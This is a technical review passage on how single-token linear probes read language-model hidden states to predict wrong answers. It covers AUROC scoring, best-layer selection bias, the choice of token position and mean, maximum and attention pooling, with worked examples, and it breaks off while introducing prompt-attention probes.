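# Single-token linear probes for detecting language-model errors: missed signals and best-layer bias

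## How a correctness probe is built and scored

A correctness probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and predicts whether the model's answer to a question is wrong. Training adjusts only the probe, not the model. The main aim is to warn users about wrong answers before they rely on them, since language models state errors as fluently as facts and the wording of an answer gives little warning. Probes are also used as evidence in the debate over whether a model in some sense "knows" that it is wrong.

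The usual correctness probe is a single-token linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the activations at one token and one layer. Researchers usually fit such a probe at many layers and report the layer that scored best. The probe can miss information that the model holds at other tokens, or in a form that no weighted sum picks up, and its score then understates what the model holds. Reporting only the best layer can also make the score overstate how well the probe will do on new data.

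### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, partly by bringing in information from other positions. In the models that matter here this information flows only forward: the vector at a position depends on its own token and on earlier ones, never on later ones. The hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token position after one layer. (Many papers call it the residual-stream activation, because each layer adds its output to a running total.)

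*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) uses Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 36 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers each. For a 300-token prompt, the model computes 300 × 36 = 10,800 hidden states, or about 27.6 million numbers. A single-token linear probe takes just one of these hidden states as input. Most studies choose the last token, since only its state can depend on the whole text, though some choose the exact-answer tokens, which spell out the answer itself.

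### Building one probe

Di Cicco's study is a good example to follow from start to finish because it is small and complete. It tests whether the model's state, once it has read a programming task, already indicates whether the code it is about to write will work.

1. Collect questions and answers. Di Cicco took 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and had the model write one program for each.
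2. Label the answers. The unit tests that come with each task settled the matter: 266 programs failed and 178 passed. Write y = 1 for a failure and y = 0 for a pass.
3. Save the hidden states. Di Cicco ran the model once over each prompt and stored the state h at the last prompt token, before the model had produced any code, for each of layers 29 to 36.
4. Fit the probe at one layer, using part of the tasks.
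5. Score the probe on the remaining tasks.

The fourth step uses logistic regression, whose formula is

p(error) = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here w is a list of 2,560 weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the weighted sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₅₆₀h₂₅₆₀. The constant b shifts this sum, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe's output depends only on how far h lies along that direction. Some papers, such as *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), use y = 1 for a correct answer instead. This only flips the signs of w and b, because 1 − sigmoid(z) = sigmoid(−z).

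Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the probe gives to the true label. The loss on a single example is 0.11 if p = 0.9, 0.69 if p = 0.5, and 4.6 if p = 0.01, so confident mistakes dominate the average. The loss normally also includes an L2 penalty, proportional to the squared length of w, which discourages extreme weights.

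The penalty matters because data are scarce. Di Cicco trained on 80 percent of the tasks, about 355, while w and b contain 2,561 adjustable numbers in total. With more adjustable numbers than examples, a linear function can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones, so a perfect score on the training tasks would not show that the probe can detect errors. Di Cicco therefore also compressed the states before training, using principal component analysis (which keeps the directions along which the states vary most), and chose the penalty strength from five values. Across repeated splits, the best-scoring combination of layer and penalty most often used the strongest of the five.

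On tasks held out of training, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.881 (chance is 0.5) over 50 random splits, with a 95 percent interval of ±0.008. All 50 splits use the same 444 tasks, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty about new tasks.

Some of the signal is superficial. Prompt length alone, without any hidden states, predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.657. When Di Cicco subtracted the part of each of the 2,560 numbers that was linearly predictable from prompt length, the probe still reached 0.842. But length is only one surface property. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, so a probe could do well by detecting how hard a task is in general, even if the state contained nothing specific to this model's failure.

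### AUROC on six answers

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Suppose a probe gives three wrong answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three right answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. A 1 marks each pair in which the wrong answer has the higher score:

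| | Right, 0.7 | Right, 0.3 | Right, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The probe puts seven of the nine pairs in the right order, so its AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots the share of wrong answers caught against the share of right answers falsely flagged as the cut-off moves. The area under this curve equals the fraction of pairs in the right order.

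AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all six scores leaves it at 7/9. Accuracy can change, however. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies four of the six answers correctly using the original scores, but only three using the halved scores, which all fall below the cut-off. AUROC therefore does not measure whether a score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of error, and the constant b does not affect it.

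Some papers score linear probes quite differently. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes on right and wrong answers and used AUROC on a development set to choose the layer. They then reported the average probability of being correct that the probe gave to the right answers in the test set. Their headline contrast, that models encode rare facts with 84 percent "separability" but express them only 54 percent of the time, puts such an average next to an accuracy. A probe that gave 0.84 to every answer, right or wrong, would also score 84 percent. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute values of their measures are not comparable and rely on rankings instead, but the headline still encourages readers to compare the two percentages.

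### Training, validation and test data

A sound evaluation splits the data into three sets. Researchers use the training set to fit w and b, and the validation (or development) set to make all other choices, such as the penalty, the layer and perhaps the token. They compute the final score on the test set, which they don't use for any choice. When examples are few, researchers use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts and train on four while holding out the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once.

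Leakage is the use of test data in fitting or selecting a probe. For correctness probes, the leak that matters most is picking the layer by its test score, because it produces selection optimism: the reported score is higher than the score the chosen layer would be expected to get on new data. Di Cicco avoided this by choosing the layer using only the training part of each split.

A subtler leak occurs when related examples fall on both sides of a split. Cho and colleagues had a right and a wrong answer for each question, and they kept all answers to a question in the same part so that no probe was tested on a question used to train it. The training and test questions still came from the same collection. When they trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on three other question sets, the average AUROCs for eight models ranged from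 0.39 to 0.66. Mistral-7B had the lowest, which is worse than guessing, and the GPT-2 models did no better than chance. By itself, a high held-out score shows only that a probe works on more questions of the same kind.

### Where the method came from

The word "probe" in this sense goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a separate linear classifier at each layer of an image-classification network to predict the image's class, without changing the network itself. In ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' error on validation images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, dropping at nearly every step.

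Probe results can mislead. A probe with too many inputs may fit noise, as Di Cicco's could have. In a small network for handwritten digits, random, untrained layers cut the probe's test error from 8 to 2 percent, so a low error does not necessarily mean that the network has learned what the probe predicts.

Image networks are trained to output image classes, so the classes become easier for a probe to read in later layers. Training a language model puts no comparable pressure on the label "this answer is wrong", and probes for that label do not improve steadily with depth. Di Cicco found a shallow plateau peaking at layer 30 of 36. In the models of a billion or more parameters that Cho and colleagues tested, the best layer was between 46 and 75 percent of the way up.

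In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) moved to predicting language models' own errors. The Anthropic team added an extra output to models of up to 52 billion parameters and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. For each question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and used the share of correct ones as the target. They read the prediction at the last token of the question. On held-out trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.864. But they fine-tuned the entire model along with the new output, so the figure measures what a model can learn to represent about its own errors. The model's states before fine-tuning may have held less of this information.

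Kadavath and colleagues also worried that P(IK) might track how hard a question is in general. They compared two models of equal size trained on different data, using only trivia questions that exactly one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions it got right and 0.408 on those it got wrong; the second model's averages were 0.477 and 0.409. Both models scored higher on the questions they got right, so some of the signal is specific to the model. But the differences are small, and general difficulty may well account for much of the rest.

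Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, wrote or collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. They fed these to two frozen language models, OPT-6.7b and LLAMA2-7b, and saved each model's internal state at the final word. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best of five candidate layers, it labelled 71 percent of statements correctly for OPT and 83 percent for LLAMA2. When they shuffled the labels at random, accuracy on the training data dropped from 86.4 to 62.5 percent. They took this as a sign that the classifier cannot fully memorise its data, but 62.5 percent is still well above chance, so it can memorise some of the random labels.

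### Prepared answers and generated answers

Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on statements they had prepared and on statements OPT had generated. The two cases differ enough to name separately.

In the paired-example setting, the model reads prepared right and wrong answers. Cho and colleagues paired each of 817 TruthfulQA questions with both correct and incorrect answers, so a question's topic or difficulty doesn't help the probe tell them apart. They took the model's state at the last token of each example, and a linear probe reached AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.97 on eleven models. They say that this result concerns text supplied to the model, and they leave the model's own answers to later work.

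In the free-generation setting, the model answers in its own words and someone has to establish which answers are wrong, as Di Cicco did with unit tests. This is the situation in which a user would want a warning. It lacks the balance of the paired design, because wrong answers are concentrated among hard questions and right answers among easy ones, so a probe can score well by detecting difficulty alone. But the errors themselves may be harder to detect because they are the model's own. Kadavath and colleagues also asked models in words to judge proposed answers, and models of every size sorted smaller models' answers into right and wrong more easily. They suggest that a model's own errors lie close to its boundary between plausible and implausible, whereas somebody else's errors are easier to spot.

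Azaria and Mitchell's results are consistent with that suggestion but don't prove it. OPT produced 245 usable statements, of which human judges rated 48.6 percent true. At layer 20, the best layer for the prepared statements, accuracy was 71 percent on those statements and 60 percent on OPT's own. The best layer for OPT's statements was layer 28, with an accuracy of 64 percent and an AUROC of 0.76. Part of the loss came from the cut-off, since the classifier labeled about 70 percent of the generated sentences true. When Azaria and Mitchell used 30 percent of the sentences to set a stricter cut-off, accuracy at layer 28 on the rest rose to 71 percent. The remaining difference has at least two possible causes. The classifier had trained only on prepared sentences, most of them built from a template, and the generated sentences were looser in wording and less clearly true or false.

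When a model generates text freely, a probe can read its hidden state before or after it answers. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) describes one probe that reads a finished statement and predicts whether it is true, and another that reads only the question and predicts whether the model's answer will be truthful. The second probe can warn of a likely error before the model answers. However, if the model answers the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another, this probe cannot distinguish the two answers, because the hidden state at the end of the question is the same each time.

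### Which readout should score higher

A readout is the function that a probe applies to the hidden states. Suppose that training data were unlimited, so that every kind of readout could reach its best possible AUROC on a given set of questions and answers. For any state h at one token and one layer, the following would then hold:

best linear readout of h ≤ best readout of any kind of h ≤ best readout of all tokens and layers.

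AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one wrong and one right answer, that a score orders correctly. Suppose that one of two inputs, x and x′, came from a wrong answer and the other from a right answer. Let p₁(x) be how often x occurs among wrong answers and p₀(x) how often it occurs among right ones. The chance that x came from the wrong answer is proportional to p₁(x)·p₀(x′), and the chance that x′ did is proportional to p₁(x′)·p₀(x). So x is more likely to have come from the wrong answer exactly when its likelihood ratio, p₁(x)/p₀(x), is larger than that of x′. For example, if x occurs in 30 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones, while x′ occurs in 20 percent of each, the ratios are 3 and 1, the products are 0.06 and 0.02, and x is the one from the wrong answer three times in four. A score that ranks inputs by likelihood ratio makes the more probable choice on every pair,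 so no other score computed from the same input can have a higher AUROC.

The first inequality holds because a linear readout is a function of h, and no function of h can beat the likelihood ratio of h. A linear readout can match it, for instance when the states for right and wrong answers follow Gaussian distributions that differ only in their means. The second inequality holds because a readout that receives all tokens and layers can ignore everything except h, so the additional input cannot make the best readout worse.

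Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, a theorem by which processing never adds information. In a language model, all the states of layer 21 together cannot reveal more than all the states of layer 20 together, since the model computes the former from the latter. The state at a single position can still gain information at layer 21, because the layer can bring it in from elsewhere in the text. The theorem also does not cover linear readouts, which improved with depth in ResNet-50 even though the total information could not grow. Researchers therefore have no theorem for choosing the best layer for a single-token linear probe, so they try many.

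A probe that uses more of the hidden state can score lower than one that uses less, partly because data is limited. Cho and colleagues trained probes on a growing number of directions in the hidden state, starting with those most closely tied to the labels. For GPT-2, the smallest of their models, AUROC was 0.758 with three directions and 0.621 with 32. The 32 include the first three, so with unlimited data the probe could have ignored the other 29 and lost nothing. AUROC peaked at between two and eight directions for all eleven models, which Cho and colleagues read as a sign that correctness takes up very few dimensions. But they also found that an ordinary logistic regression with an L2 penalty reached 0.80 on GPT-2's full 768-dimensional states, so much of the decline with more directions must come from how their method fits those directions to scarce labels.

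Choosing the highest of many scores tends to overstate how well a probe performs. Each measured score is the true score plus random error, and the error in the highest of 36 scores is probably positive. So a linear probe at the best of 36 layers can score higher than a richer probe that the researcher fitted only once, even when the richer probe would do better on new data.

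## What a single token position can miss

A probe that reads one token can use only the information the model has gathered at that token. Attention moves information forward between positions. At each layer, the model takes a weighted average of information from the current position and all earlier ones. Later positions get a weight of zero. This rule, called causal attention, prevents the model from copying the words it has to predict during training.

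Most studies probe the last token because it can draw on the whole text, but next-token prediction doesn't specifically train the model to store there whether the answer is right. After a finished answer, the next token is usually an end marker or the start of another sentence, and an earlier error rarely changes that prediction. If a later token does depend on an earlier fact, attention can retrieve the fact from its original position, so the model doesn't have to copy it forward.

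### One wrong date at five tokens

Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened, and the model replies, "The Suez Canal opened in 1867. It links the Mediterranean Sea to the Red Sea. Ships use it to travel between Europe and Asia without sailing around Africa." The canal opened in 1869, but the rest of the reply is true. Suppose the model's vocabulary splits the year into two tokens, "18" and "67".

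| Token | Text available to the model there | What the hidden state can hold about the error |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The question | A forecast: how likely a wrong date is |
| "18" | The question and "The Suez Canal opened in 18" | Still a forecast, since 1869 begins the same way |
| "67" | The question and the full date | Whether 1867 fits what the model has learned about the canal |
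| Full stop of the first sentence | The whole first sentence | The same, if the model carries it one token further |
| Final full stop | The whole answer | The same, if it survives two true sentences |

The error enters the text at "67", so earlier states can't encode that it has occurred. Any later state can encode this, but might not. If the model learned the wrong year in training, the state at "67" may look just like the state after a correct date, in which case a probe won't detect the error at any position.

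The best position also depends on where the error is. If the date were right but the third sentence wrongly had ships avoiding South America, only the final full stop would come after the mistake.

### The last prompt token

A probe at the last prompt token gives every answer to the same question the same score, which limits the AUROC it can reach with any readout.

For example, suppose half the questions are easy and 20 percent of the model's answers to them are wrong, while the other half are hard and 80 percent are wrong. The best possible probe gives all answers to hard questions one score and all answers to easy questions a single lower score. Hard questions account for 80 percent of the wrong answers, and easy questions for 80 percent of the right ones. The probe therefore scores a random wrong answer above a random right one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and ties them with probability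 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. If every question had the same error rate, the highest possible AUROC would be 0.5.

The ceiling disappears under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Each question then has a single answer, and the prompt alone determines whether that answer is wrong. The state at the last prompt token could in principle be used to predict the error, even though the model has not yet written the answer. This weakness of the last prompt token therefore can't be detected in studies that collect one answer per question.

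How well the hidden state at one token predicts the model's later behavior varies by task. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on the last prompt token of Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 18 of 32. The model had to write an explanation before answering each multiple-choice question. The probes predicted its choice better than chance on all eight datasets, and with 88 percent accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions. Other probes predicted whether the model would decline to answer. These probes could abstain when uncertain, and were right more than 90 percent of the time when they made a prediction. The share of cases they predicted ranged from about 15 percent in one set of questions to 83 percent in a mix of harmful and harmless requests.

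Yet probes for whether the chosen option would be wrong did little better than guessing. Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe cannot detect a property the model has no knowledge of. That explanation can't hold for every task, since Di Cicco predicted failing programs well from the same position, perhaps by detecting how hard each task was. Multiple-choice questions may vary less in difficulty.

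Hidden states later in the text can improve the forecast. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this on models that pass the text through the same layers several times. At the line that gives the final answer, a baseline combining surface features of the text with the end-of-prompt state had an AUROC of 0.709, and adding the other hidden states raised this to 0.758. The 95 percent interval for the gain runs from 0.008 to 0.089, so the gain could be very small. A signal also remained in comparisons between two answers to the same question, which the state at the last prompt token cannot distinguish.

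### The exact answer

The best-known evidence that the choice of token matters comes from Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They had four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters generate free-form answers on ten datasets with greedy decoding. They then trained linear probes at several token positions, choosing the layer for each position on validation data. The new position was the exact answer, meaning the tokens whose modification would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of what follows. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…", the exact answer is "Hartford".

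The AUROCs below are for the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and Math contains arithmetic problems. In Winobias, the model must work out which of two people a pronoun refers to.

| Position | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Winobias | Llama, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
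| Last token of exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Second-last generated token | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Probing at the exact answer instead of the last generated token raised the score by between 0.02 and 0.18. For Mistral on TriviaQA, probing at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, also beat probing at the last generated token. The signal was strong right after the prompt, faded as the response began, peaked at the exact answer, then fell and partly recovered towards the end.

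In the full results, other tokens sometimes did better than the exact answer. For the base version of Mistral-7b, the last prompt token did better at judging whether one sentence follows from another (0.88 against 0.84), and the last generated token did slightly better on questions about film roles (0.79 against 0.78). On Winobias, with the same model, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.84 at the second-last generated token to 0.65 at the last. Attention could have brought the same information to both positions, but a linear probe recovered much less of it at the last one.

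Orgad and colleagues got better results at the last token of the exact answer than at its first. In the Suez example, the date may still turn out right at "18", which may be why. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) looks at simpler signals, such as the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, and reports that the first token of a wrong passage stands out more than the tokens after it. The two findings are compatible because, once a model has started on a wrong name, the remaining syllables are easy to predict and the model gives them high probabilities, but the hidden state at the end of the name may still reflect a poor fit with the question.

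The position of the exact answer is useful even without a probe. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the lowest raw output score (logit) in the whole answer detected errors with an AUROC of 0.63; restricting the minimum to the exact answer raised this to 0.75. A probe at this position can also help distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one the probe scored as most likely to be correct, which improved accuracy on all three datasets.

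Probing at the exact answer takes extra work because the answer must first be found in the model's text. When a task allowed only a few possible answers, simple rules were enough. For open questions, Orgad and colleagues first searched the text for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they prompted Mistral-7b-Instruct up to five times to copy out the words that answered the question. They dropped questions for which this failed, so the AUROCs don't cover responses in which no exact answer could be identified.

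This procedure finds most of the right answers by searching for the reference answer, but uses a language model to find the wrong ones. If the language model tends to copy out longer phrases, the probe could detect that difference instead of the error. Orgad and colleagues used the search to save computation, and they note that a language model could do all the extraction. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA examples, each of their four models extracted exact answers from its own output in 95 to 99 percent of cases. The trial did not measure the AUROC that a probe would then reach.

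*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) later extended the idea to the prompt by also studying exact question tokens, such as "South Carolina" and "capital" in a question about that state's capital. These tokens come before the answer, so probes on them have the same accuracy ceiling as probes on the last prompt token.

### The end of the first sentence

Another position to probe is the end of the first sentence, which takes less computation to find than the exact answer. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, argue that locating the exact answer is impractical because it requires knowing the correct answer beforehand. Orgad and colleagues' shortcut does require this, but their definition requires only an extra call to a language model. Still, an extra call for every answer is a lot of computation for a method whose appeal is that it needs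 almost none.

An alternative, first-sentence truncation, relies on models usually answering in the first sentence. A simple program finds the first full stop that is not part of an ellipsis, a decimal number, an abbreviation or an initial, and the probe reads the hidden state there. In the Suez answer, this is the full stop after "1867", one token after the error.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on five question-answering datasets, using 9,000 training examples for each. They capped answers at 30 tokens and chose layers by a rule based on the geometry of the hidden states. Their probe was a small neural network, so the gains for a linear probe may differ. The average AUROCs were:

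| Model | Last generated token | End of first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.725 | 0.875 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.790 | 0.858 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.754 | 0.834 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.706 | 0.786 |

The gain does not depend on the method of choosing the layer. Selecting the layer by validation loss instead of the paper's own rule raised the average for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by the same amount, from 0.725 to 0.875. Under the paper's rule, that model's AUROC on SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, rose from 0.638 to 0.890.

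Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to noise late in the output, and the contrast between the two instruction-tuned models is good evidence for this. Mistral usually stops after one sentence, so its last generated token is close to the end of the first sentence. Llama often continues until it reaches the 30-token limit. Asked in which corner of Missouri a radio station was, it named the Ozark Mountains and then repeated itself until the limit cut it off after "the Ozark Mountains of". The hidden state at "of" is used to predict a place name, which depends little on whether the answer was right. After truncation the two models score almost the same, as one would expect if Llama's extra text had caused most of the gap.

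Some of the gain must therefore come from the length limit, which often leaves the last generated token in the middle of a sentence. A model that finished its answers would probably benefit less, as Mistral did.

The rule also fails when the first sentence doesn't contain the final answer. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama was asked whether two film directors shared a nationality. Its response began with "No", then described both as American, and ended with "So the answer is yes". A probe at the first full stop reads the wrong answer before the model corrects it. Step-by-step solutions to maths problems cause the same problem, because the result comes at the end.

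A fixed rule for choosing which token to probe cannot track an error that may occur anywhere in the answer. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) instead treats an answer as a collection of tokens, only a few of which may show the error, and selects those with the highest scores. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, address the same problem.

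### Before or after the answer

Studies disagree about whether a probe does better before or after the model answers, so some, such as *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), test both positions. A probe at the later position has more information available and scores higher in most direct comparisons. For a model running on a local device, *HARISSA* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.63 before the answer and 0.83 after it on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 0.81 and 0.92 on a set of hard reasoning tasks. But *HARISSA* also fine-tunes its models to predict correctness at the later position, which may account for part of the gap.

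Other results suggest a smaller difference. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a detector trained on questions with complete answers and then tested on only the opening part of each answer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that require several steps of reasoning, its AUROC rose by 4.9 points as the share of the answer it saw grew from 5 to 100 percent, so most of the information it used was available almost from the start. If anything, the comparison favours complete answers, because the detector was never trained on partial ones.

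Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found a case in which probing before the answer worked better than probing near its end. Their method inserts a few trainable vectors into the model's input and trains them together with a linear probe, while the model's weights stay fixed. They tested three sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on trivia, school maths and MedQA. An ordinary linear probe at the second-last token of the finished answer reached AUROCs between 0.514 and 0.821. A probe at the last prompt token, trained with the inserted vectors, outperformed the ordinary probe in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

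A probe at the last prompt token can outperform one that has the whole answer available, but Mrykhin and Malykh changed the method along with the position. The inserted vectors alter the hidden states that follow them, so the model's computation differs from what it would be on the original prompt. The result shows that training can make a good forecast readable at the last prompt token. It does not show that the unmodified state holds more information there than at the end of the answer. Their test sets also contain one answer per question, so the probe never had to separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

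The best layer can also depend on the token. In the 32-billion-parameter model, which has 64 layers, the median best layer across the three datasets was 53 before the answer and 57 near its end. In the two smaller models the median was the same at both positions. A researcher who picks the best layer at one token and then uses that layer at another may therefore understate how well a probe at the second token could do.

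## Readouts that combine many tokens

A probe can use the hidden states of many tokens, rather than just one, and combine them into a single score. It can average across tokens, take the maximum, or learn how much weight to give each token. Tokens with no information about the error can add noise to the score.

### Mean, maximum and attention

Let h₁, …, hₙ be the hidden states of n tokens at one layer, and let sₜ = w·hₜ + b be a linear probe's score for token t.

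Mean pooling averages the states, then applies the linear probe to the average:

score = w·[(h₁ + … + hₙ)/n] + b.

A mean-pooled linear probe averages the tokens' activations and then takes a weighted sum. This gives the same number as applying a single-token linear probe to every token and averaging the scores, (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n, which is how *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines it. The equality holds for the scores before the sigmoid, but not generally for the probabilities after it. For example, if two tokens score 4 and −2, the average score is 1, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.73. Applying the sigmoid to each score first gives probabilities of 0.98 and 0.12, and their average is 0.55.

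Maximum pooling takes the highest score of any token:

score = max(s₁, …, sₙ).

A probe on the averaged states cannot generally reproduce the highest token score. An answer with token scores of 1 and 1 has the same mean as one with scores of 2 and 0, but a different maximum. Some papers use the name for a different operation. One of the readouts in Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, takes the maximum of each number in the hidden state across tokens, then applies a linear function. Suppose two tokens have the states (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the weights are (1, −1). The token scores are 3 and −3, so the highest is 3. Taking the maximum of each number first gives (3, 3), which scores 0.

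An attention probe has a second learned vector, q, called the query, which sets the weight of each token:

αₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / [exp(q·h₁) + … + exp(q·hₙ)]

score = α₁s₁ + … + αₙsₙ.

The weights are positive and add up to 1. They depend on the states, with a higher q·hₜ giving a token more weight, so the readout is nonlinear. With fixed weights, it would be linear. Setting q = 0 gives mean pooling, where every token has weight 1/n. If q points in the same direction as w and is very long, almost all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token, and the probe behaves like maximum pooling. Many attention probes have several "heads", each with its own q and w, and add up their results. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also adds a learned term that favors earlier or later positions, which allows the probe to act like a last-token probe.

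### When averaging helps and when it hurts

A simple model shows what each readout gains or loses. Suppose that each token's score follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that its mean is higher by d for wrong answers than for right ones. Call d the token's separation. The difference between the scores of a random wrong answer and a random right one then has mean d and variance 2, so

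AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. If the tokens are independent and the readout gives them weights a₁, …, aₙ, the combined score has the separation

D = (a₁d₁ + … + aₙdₙ) / √(a₁² + … + aₙ²).

Suppose an answer has four tokens, each with a separation of 1. One token alone gives an AUROC of Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. Adding the four scores multiplies the signal by four but the noise by only two, so the separation rises to D = 4/√4 = 2 and the AUROC to Φ(2/√2) = 0.92. Averaging the scores gives the same AUROC, because dividing every sum by four does not change how the answers rank.

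Now suppose that only one of twenty tokens carries any evidence, with a separation of 2. Reading that token gives 0.92. The mean of all twenty has D = 2/√20 = 0.45 and an AUROC of only 0.62, because nineteen tokens contribute noise and nothing else. Maximum pooling falls between the best and worst readouts in both cases:

| Readout | Four tokens, each with separation 1 | One token with separation 2 among twenty |
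|---|---|---|
| One informative token | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Maximum over all tokens | about 0.85 | 0.72 |

The AUROC of 0.92 for one token among twenty applies only if the researcher knows which token to read. A token picked at random would be uninformative 19 times in 20, and its AUROC in those cases would be 0.5.

The best weights in this model are proportional to the separations, aₜ = dₜ. They weight the four tokens equally in the first case and put all the weight on one token in the second. An attention probe can approximate both sets of weights if the hidden states contain information about which tokens are informative and there is enough training data to learn this.

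Correlation between real tokens reduces the benefit of averaging. Neighbouring hidden states share most of their context, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. If every pair of the four tokens had a correlation of 0.5, their sum would have a variance of 10 instead of 4, and the AUROC would be 0.81 instead of 0.92.

Long texts cause a separate problem for attention probes. Suppose q·hₜ is 3 higher at the informative token than at the other nineteen in a 20-token text, so that this token gets about twenty times the weight of any other. The AUROC is 0.92, as good as reading the token alone. In a text of 2,000 tokens with the same vectors, the other 1,999 tokens together get about a hundred times the weight of the informative token, and the AUROC drops to 0.72. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long prompts when used to detect requests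 for help with cyberattacks. They replaced the weighted average in each head with a maximum, so that the rest of a long prompt would not outweigh a short harmful passage.

Maximum pooling has its own weakness in long texts, where more uninformative tokens make a high score by chance more likely. With 2,000 tokens and a separation of 2 at one token, it gives an AUROC of only 0.53. With a separation of 6, it gives 0.99, while the mean still gives 0.54. Maximum pooling therefore suits long texts if an error gives at least one token a score far outside the usual range.

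In EleutherAI's experiments, the best way to combine tokens also depended on how the evidence was spread across them. The group trained mean, last-token and attention probes on hidden states from two small Gemma models, using many text-classification datasets. The tasks included recognising topics, jailbreak attempts and professions, but not errors by the model. Mean probes were generally more accurate than last-token probes on one collection of datasets and generally less accurate on another, Neurons In A Haystack.

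Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes. Probes with one head, the version in the formula above, had mixed results against mean probes on the first collection but beat them on Neurons In A Haystack. Even eight heads had no clear advantage over last-token probes there. EleutherAI's attention probe can imitate a last-token probe, so limited data or imperfect training must have cancelled any benefit from the other tokens.

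Mean probes did better when trained with LBFGS, an optimiser suited to small problems, than with AdamW, which EleutherAI used for the attention probes. Attention probes with eight heads always beat the mean probes trained with AdamW but only usually beat those trained with LBFGS, so comparing them only with the poorly trained AdamW baseline would have overstated the gain. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes are mostly comparable to mean or last-token probes, whichever is better on a given dataset. Attention probes are therefore still useful when nobody knows in advance which of the other two will be better.

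### Attention over the prompt

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, report much larger gains for probes that read the prompt and predict whether the model will answer wrongly. They tested five models of up to about 9 billion parameters on the question sets SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts). Each prompt contained a passage and a question about it.

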